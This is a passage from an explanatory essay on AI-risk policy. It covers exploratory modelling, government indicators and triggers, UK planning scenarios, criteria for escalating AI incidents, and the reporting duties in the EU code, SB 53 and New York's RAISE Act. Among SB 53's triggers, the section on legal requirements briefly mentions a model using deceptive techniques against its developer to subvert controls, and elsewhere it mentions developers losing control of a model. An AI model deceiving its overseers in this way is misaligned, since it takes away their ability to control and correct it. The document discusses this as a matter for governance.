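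If the model included a rival that reacts, the lead would shrink or grow during the pause instead of staying fixed. Some researchers now use language models as the competitors. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), different models played a simplified AI race and responded differently to risk and to their opponents. They could recite the rules and still lose track of the state of the game, and rewording the game's description without changing its meaning could change how they played. The paper calls its findings exploratory. An analyst using such players would need to run each future with several models and several wordings, or might mistake an effect of the wording for the behaviour of a rival company.

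### Whether such a model misleads

Nobody understands the growth of AI capabilities well enough to simulate it with confidence, and people can give a simulation's precise numbers more weight than they should. Drescher's critics could fairly say that a think tank would be better off with no model than with one that leads it to prepare for the wrong crisis.

The usual reply is Steven Bankes's 1993 distinction between consolidative and exploratory modelling. Consolidative modelling combines what analysts know into a single model that stands in for the real system, so errors in the model become errors in the forecast. In exploratory modelling, analysts treat many models as plausible and rely on none of them. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) accordingly doesn't start from a best estimate of the future. Lempert says the computation is meant to improve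 decisions rather than predictions.

Someone who expects a doubling time of three months and someone who expects eight can both use the worked example to see that building early does at least as well as moving the alert, provided that the alert is accurate. They can then argue about how accurate the alert is, which testers can investigate. The example gives no information about when a dangerous model will arrive or how likely the developer is to be late.

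The reply has limits, because a comparison between policies depends on the model's rules as much as a forecast does. If the analyst had not tried a late alert, the ranking would have seemed to hold in every case. Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, warns that exploration "can produce false confidence as easily as genuine insight". The paper is about simulations in which language models stand in for people. Chen worries that policymakers will treat these simulations as a crystal ball, asking one question at a time and judging each answer instead of comparing many runs.

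Wilmes's results show how this could happen even with a conventional model. In two thirds of the simulated arms races, at least one country spent more than 46% of its national income on defence, a level she considered extremely high. She still thought the model was adequate for finding the conditions that lead to arms races, though not for estimating their cost. But she ranked strategies by how many arms races they prevented, so her ranking depends partly on runs that reach conditions no real country is likely to reach. A careful analyst would repeat the comparison without those runs and report whether the ranking changed.

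Better data would help with some of this. Several organisations publish estimates of *d*, at least for software and hacking, but developers rarely say how long a safeguard took from the first decision to working protection. OpenAI described its safeguards for the High level only as a months-long effort. If developers published the dates when they started and finished each safeguard, analysts could replace the invented range for *L* with a measured one, and outsiders could see which row of the table each company was in.

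## Government planning with indicators

A developer with one safeguard to build can compare the warning it expects with the time the work takes. A government has to make this comparison for dozens of policies at once, with lead times from days for an emergency order to years for a new welfare scheme. In their RAND review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues advise officials to sort policies by how much each one depends on when AGI will arrive, rather than wait for agreement on the date.

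### Policies for any future and policies for some

Some policies are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through methods quite unlike today's, because they do not depend on a particular kind of AI. For governments, Sarma and colleagues list expert staff, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking trends, and forums for international coordination.

Other policies make sense only on some timelines. Strict near-term safety requirements depend on dangerous systems being close, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs depends on their being further off. Officials who choose such a policy should state the assumption behind it and plan to reconsider that assumption as evidence comes in.

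Many people argue that governments should plan for early arrival, because preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. If transformative AI takes until 2050, a government that started in the 2020s will only have paid early for testers and monitoring, which are useful anyway. Sarma and colleagues reply that this reasoning can justify almost any spending, an objection critics also made to the Pentagon's planning for "uncertainty". Premature rules also do harm that is easy to overlook, partly because nobody can count the inventions never pursued. They favour large companies over start-ups, obstruct defensive uses of AI and discourage research.

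Sorting the policies can show that a government should hire people to test AI systems, but not whether it should hire 50 or 500.

### A different trigger for each kind of policy

Sarma and colleagues then match each area of policy to the evidence that should prompt action.

| Area | What should prompt action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | A demonstrated dangerous ability | The danger exists before anyone sells the model |
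| Innovation and competitiveness | Nothing, because support should be continuous | Research, training and construction take years, and stopping and starting wastes money |
| Jobs, education and welfare | Observed effects on jobs, wages and productivity | Officials can measure these effects and adjust their response |

A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Governments therefore have to test models before release, which requires access to unreleased systems and staff who can assess them. For these policies, Sarma and colleagues recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines. A demonstration of the capability would trigger action as late as a developer's capability threshold does, so officials would have to start building the protections before the demonstration.

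Extra unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that people keep when they change employer also take years to legislate and set up, so Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare them before many people lose work. Governments would then use employment figures only to decide when to start the payments. If AI quickly automated much office work, retraining could fail even if the programmes were ready, because there might be no comparable jobs to train for.

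Innovation support needs no trigger of its own, but it can affect the other two areas. Public money for AI research and data centres may bring dangerous capabilities sooner, leaving less time for work in those areas. Sarma and colleagues accept that their categories overlap but don't discuss this effect.

### Five indicators and how they aged

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues drew up a table of indicators to help officials follow events. Each indicator bears on a dispute among forecasters, such as whether current methods can produce general reasoning or whether AI-assisted research will speed itself up.

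| Domain | What to watch | Status in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Reasoning tests that a model can't pass from memory | Level with experts on some tests, well below them on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath |
| Automated AI research | Share of research and engineering tasks that AI does | Large reported gains in productivity, but people direct the strategy and devise new hypotheses |
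| Economic use | Productivity, depth of adoption, national statistics | Some workers are more productive, with no visible effect on the whole economy |
| Investment in computing | Cost of training runs, and whether ability still rises with cost | $100 million to $1 billion for a leading run |
| Sensitive abilities | Tests of cyber, biological and autonomous operations | Broad knowledge, limited ability to carry out complex operations alone |

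Two of the five status entries are now out of date. On sensitive abilities, Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated network attack in April, and OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September. On fluid intelligence, FrontierMath scores reached 94% in September, by Todd's count. The entry on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, was doubtful from the start, because Sarma and colleagues themselves report that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored about 85% by February.

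The entry on AI research is harder to judge. Sarma and colleagues suggest that plans built on long timelines would need revision once AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, and did at least large parts of the task in more than 90%. If "substantially automated" means the AI leads, Anthropic was about halfway to the threshold. If it means the AI does large parts under close direction, Anthropic had already passed it. Their other example is an AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks, but METR can't reliably measure tasks longer than about 16 hours.

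The economic entry has stayed accurate for longer. Todd found that most forecasters had correctly expected little effect on employment or national income so far. An official who watched only the economy would have seen little change that year and missed several warnings from cyber tests.

### Whether a trigger should act by itself

Sarma and colleagues advise against turning such a table into trip wires that set off a response automatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, as their own 50% mark shows. People also dispute what it means when a model crosses a threshold, as METR and Anthropic staff did over the July models, even with access to internal data. The right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. AI systems have already passed professional examinations, outgrown benchmarks meant to last for years and gained users very quickly, but none of these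 milestones alone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues value indicators as a shared vocabulary for continuing assessment rather than as a way to commit to particular responses.

The last point is the weakest. No government had promised to do anything when an AI passed a law exam, so the record only shows what happens without a commitment. That is at least as good a reason to make commitments as to avoid them. Developers that had written down a response sometimes carried it out, as Anthropic did with its filters in May 2025. But Anthropic also gave up its promise to pause as it approached a later threshold, so a written promise does not guarantee a response.

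Xavier (2026) takes the opposite view in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*. He wants tighter access, independent review, more human oversight or suspension to "activate automatically" when stated abilities, patterns of incidents or signs of misuse appear. He has not tested the proposal, and he is writing mainly about ministries, courts and agencies that use AI in their own work. A tax office that suspends a model can usually go back to its old procedure for a month, but the cost of halting an industry is harder to undo.

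A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a review always reaches the right answer but takes a month. If the alarm is real, the delay does harm *D*. If it is false, acting at once wastes *C*. With a probability *p* that the alarm is real, automatic action is better on average when

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *D*).

Suppose a month's delay would do £50 million of harm. Restricting access to one model for a month costs £5 million, so an automatic restriction is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real is above 9%. Halting all large training runs costs £500 million, so an automatic halt is worthwhile only above 91%. In the earlier example of an easy cyber test, a flagged model had a 26% chance of being dangerous, which would justify the restriction but not the halt. If the delay would do £5 billion of harm, the halt would also be justified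 above 9%. People who disagree about trip wires may be disagreeing about the size of *D*.

The two positions are compatible if a trigger requires officials to make a decision but leaves open what they decide. Sarma and colleagues themselves recommend "clear reassessment triggers", and Bloom meant his Colorado thresholds to work this way. A law could make the small, reversible step automatic, then name the official who must decide on anything larger and set a deadline. The deadline would limit *T*(decide), which otherwise grows for as long as officials keep arguing.

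The law also has to specify what happens if the official does nothing. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for flagged activity is one model, because its default is to stop. A regulator could keep a temporary limit in force until the named official lifted it and published the reasons. If the default were to do nothing, the official could let the deadline pass without having to explain why.

### Putting the plans on file

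A government trigger will often require other organisations to act too, and their plans may not fit together. For example, if thieves run a stolen model on rented computers, the developer may plan to ask the cloud company to shut it down. But the cloud company may plan to wait for a government order, and the responsible agency may plan to ask the developer for proof. The model would then keep running, even though each plan is sensible on its own.

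Mengesha designed the Scenario Response Registry, a collection of if-then plans, to find such conflicts in advance. Each filing would have a standard format and a date stamp. A public authority would run the registry, and an independent panel with rotating members would write the scenarios and the auditing rules. The scenarios might be public, but only the organisations concerned would see the responses.

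Besides the bonds that companies would forfeit for failing to act, Mengesha suggests rewards for good plans, such as lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. A company with a poor score could face more audits and higher capital requirements. These incentives depend on what a company writes, however, and he acknowledges that some companies would file plans they had neither the means nor the intention to carry out, though regular exercises would expose some of these plans.

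Companies have several reasons to resist. A vague plan preserves their bargaining power with regulators and rivals. A company that slows down or keeps staff on standby pays for a benefit that everyone shares. Too many false alarms make the whole scheme less credible. Indicators that aren't constantly maintained become occasional check-ins that give no early warning, which makes further spending on them look pointless. Agencies might be just as reluctant, because their filings would expose gaps like those in the government capabilities pilot.

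Mengesha considers a worldwide registry unrealistic for now. He would start with one country, one sector or a pair of countries such as the US and the UK, with procedures that others could join later. The minimum is a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises.

### Five futures for British departments

The UK government already has scenarios that a registry could use. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published on 15 June 2026, contains five for policy teams across government. The Office built its original set in 2023 from five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, and experts chose five of the remaining 13. The new set uses six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5: capability, access to models, security, adoption, loss of jobs and global cooperation.

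AI progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates sharply in Take-Off. The Office does not estimate how likely each scenario is. It also leaves out any UK government action, so that departments can test their own policies against the same futures.

The Office asks departments how they would know which future they were heading towards and what they would have to measure, so each one must find its own signposts, which is difficult. Slow Burn and Transformation Economy both score 4 for security, so a count of serious AI incidents might not distinguish them. They score 1 and 4 respectively for jobs, but in Transformation Economy the job losses are large and sudden from 2029 onwards, and only half the people affected find new work. A welfare department that waited for the employment figures would not know which future it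 was in until the layoffs began.

The health department adapted the scenarios for its own planning. It assumed advanced AI, used the three scenarios with the most capable systems, and tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. This suited its main question of how the health service would deploy AI and benefit from it. But the department left out Open Frontier, in which open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones and misuse is widespread. Filters on hosted models do the least to prevent biological attacks in that scenario, so a department planning for epidemics should include it.

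### When to report an incident

Governments also need a rule for deciding when something that has already happened deserves attention. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, proposed eight criteria for whether an AI incident needs an international response:

1. Did AI help to cause it?
2. Does it fall in an excluded field, such as military use?
3. Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control? If so, escalate without waiting for harm.
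4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? If so, judge them together.
5. Has it caused recognised harm, at level 4 or 5 on a five-point scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries?
7. Could permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. If it was a near miss, does it reveal a weakness elsewhere?

Applying the criteria to ten cases produced five escalations, two lower-level alerts and three dismissals. A state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool was escalated at once. An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin was not, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The automatic rule for weapons therefore cannot take effect until someone confirms that AI was involved, which could take too long given the danger.

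Harm that builds up gradually caused other problems. At the peak, people were using the chatbot Grok to make about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. One image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, but Gomez and colleagues rated the whole pattern as severe. Neither this case nor one about chatbots and mental illness reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Both escalated only because the assessors judged that the harms added up, and other assessors might have disagreed.

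OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger that responded to any such harm would always be on. Gomez and colleagues recommend copying banks, which compare fraud losses with a baseline and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. Regulators would have to keep the baseline constant. If a company compared each quarter only with the one before, and the trigger were a 10% rise, cases could grow 5% every quarter without setting it off and nearly double in three and a half years.

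Cases where a model helps someone build a weapon are difficult for a different reason. The developer may see the model give dangerous instructions but not what the user does afterwards, and police may find the weapon without knowing about the conversation. Lawmakers have largely required reports only of confirmed harm. That rule can miss these cases, because neither the developer nor the police may be able to connect the model's help to the harm.

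### What the laws require

Gomez and colleagues examined the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 as they stood in April 2026, and found that both mostly require companies to report only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights must be reported only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The one trigger they found in SB 53 that does not depend on confirmed harm is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls. That trigger concerns a model's behaviour rather than its ability, and it leads to a report instead of a safeguard.

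| Instrument | What the developer decides | What the rules fix |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | How it assesses and limits systemic risk | Four areas of risk to cover, and incident reporting |
| California's SB 53 | Its approach to thresholds for catastrophic risk | Publication of that approach, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Its approach to thresholds for catastrophic risk | Publication of that approach, and incident reports within 72 hours |

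Neither the EU code nor the two state laws require a specific safeguard once a model reaches a specific dangerous capability. The EU code, which companies sign voluntarily, covers weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, but lets signatories decide what level of capability calls for which protection. The law firm Davis Polk describes both state laws as requiring large developers to publish their own approach to thresholds. If a threshold becomes inconvenient, the developer that wrote it can try to rewrite it, as Anthropic has done several times under its voluntary policy.

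The state laws do set thresholds for which companies they cover, and both use the same amounts of training compute and revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Compute is easier to check than ability, but Xavier points out that developers now improve models substantially after the main training run, so a rule based only on the scale of training will miss some of the gains. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". They want lawmakers to be able to replace the measure as well as update the number.

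New York's RAISE Act shows how hard it is for a law to be specific. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, reporting should let the government monitor effectively "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". Officials would learn of incidents sooner under the Act than under California's law, but the Act does not list the capabilities they should look for.

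The RAISE Act itself stops short of this, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) reports that it gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which could go further. If that authority extends far enough, the office could name a test for each serious danger. When a test showed that a model had reached the danger, its developer would have to notify the office within 72 hours and say which safeguards it would apply and when they would be ready. That would force a decision before anyone was hurt, and leave the choice of safeguards to people who had seen the model.
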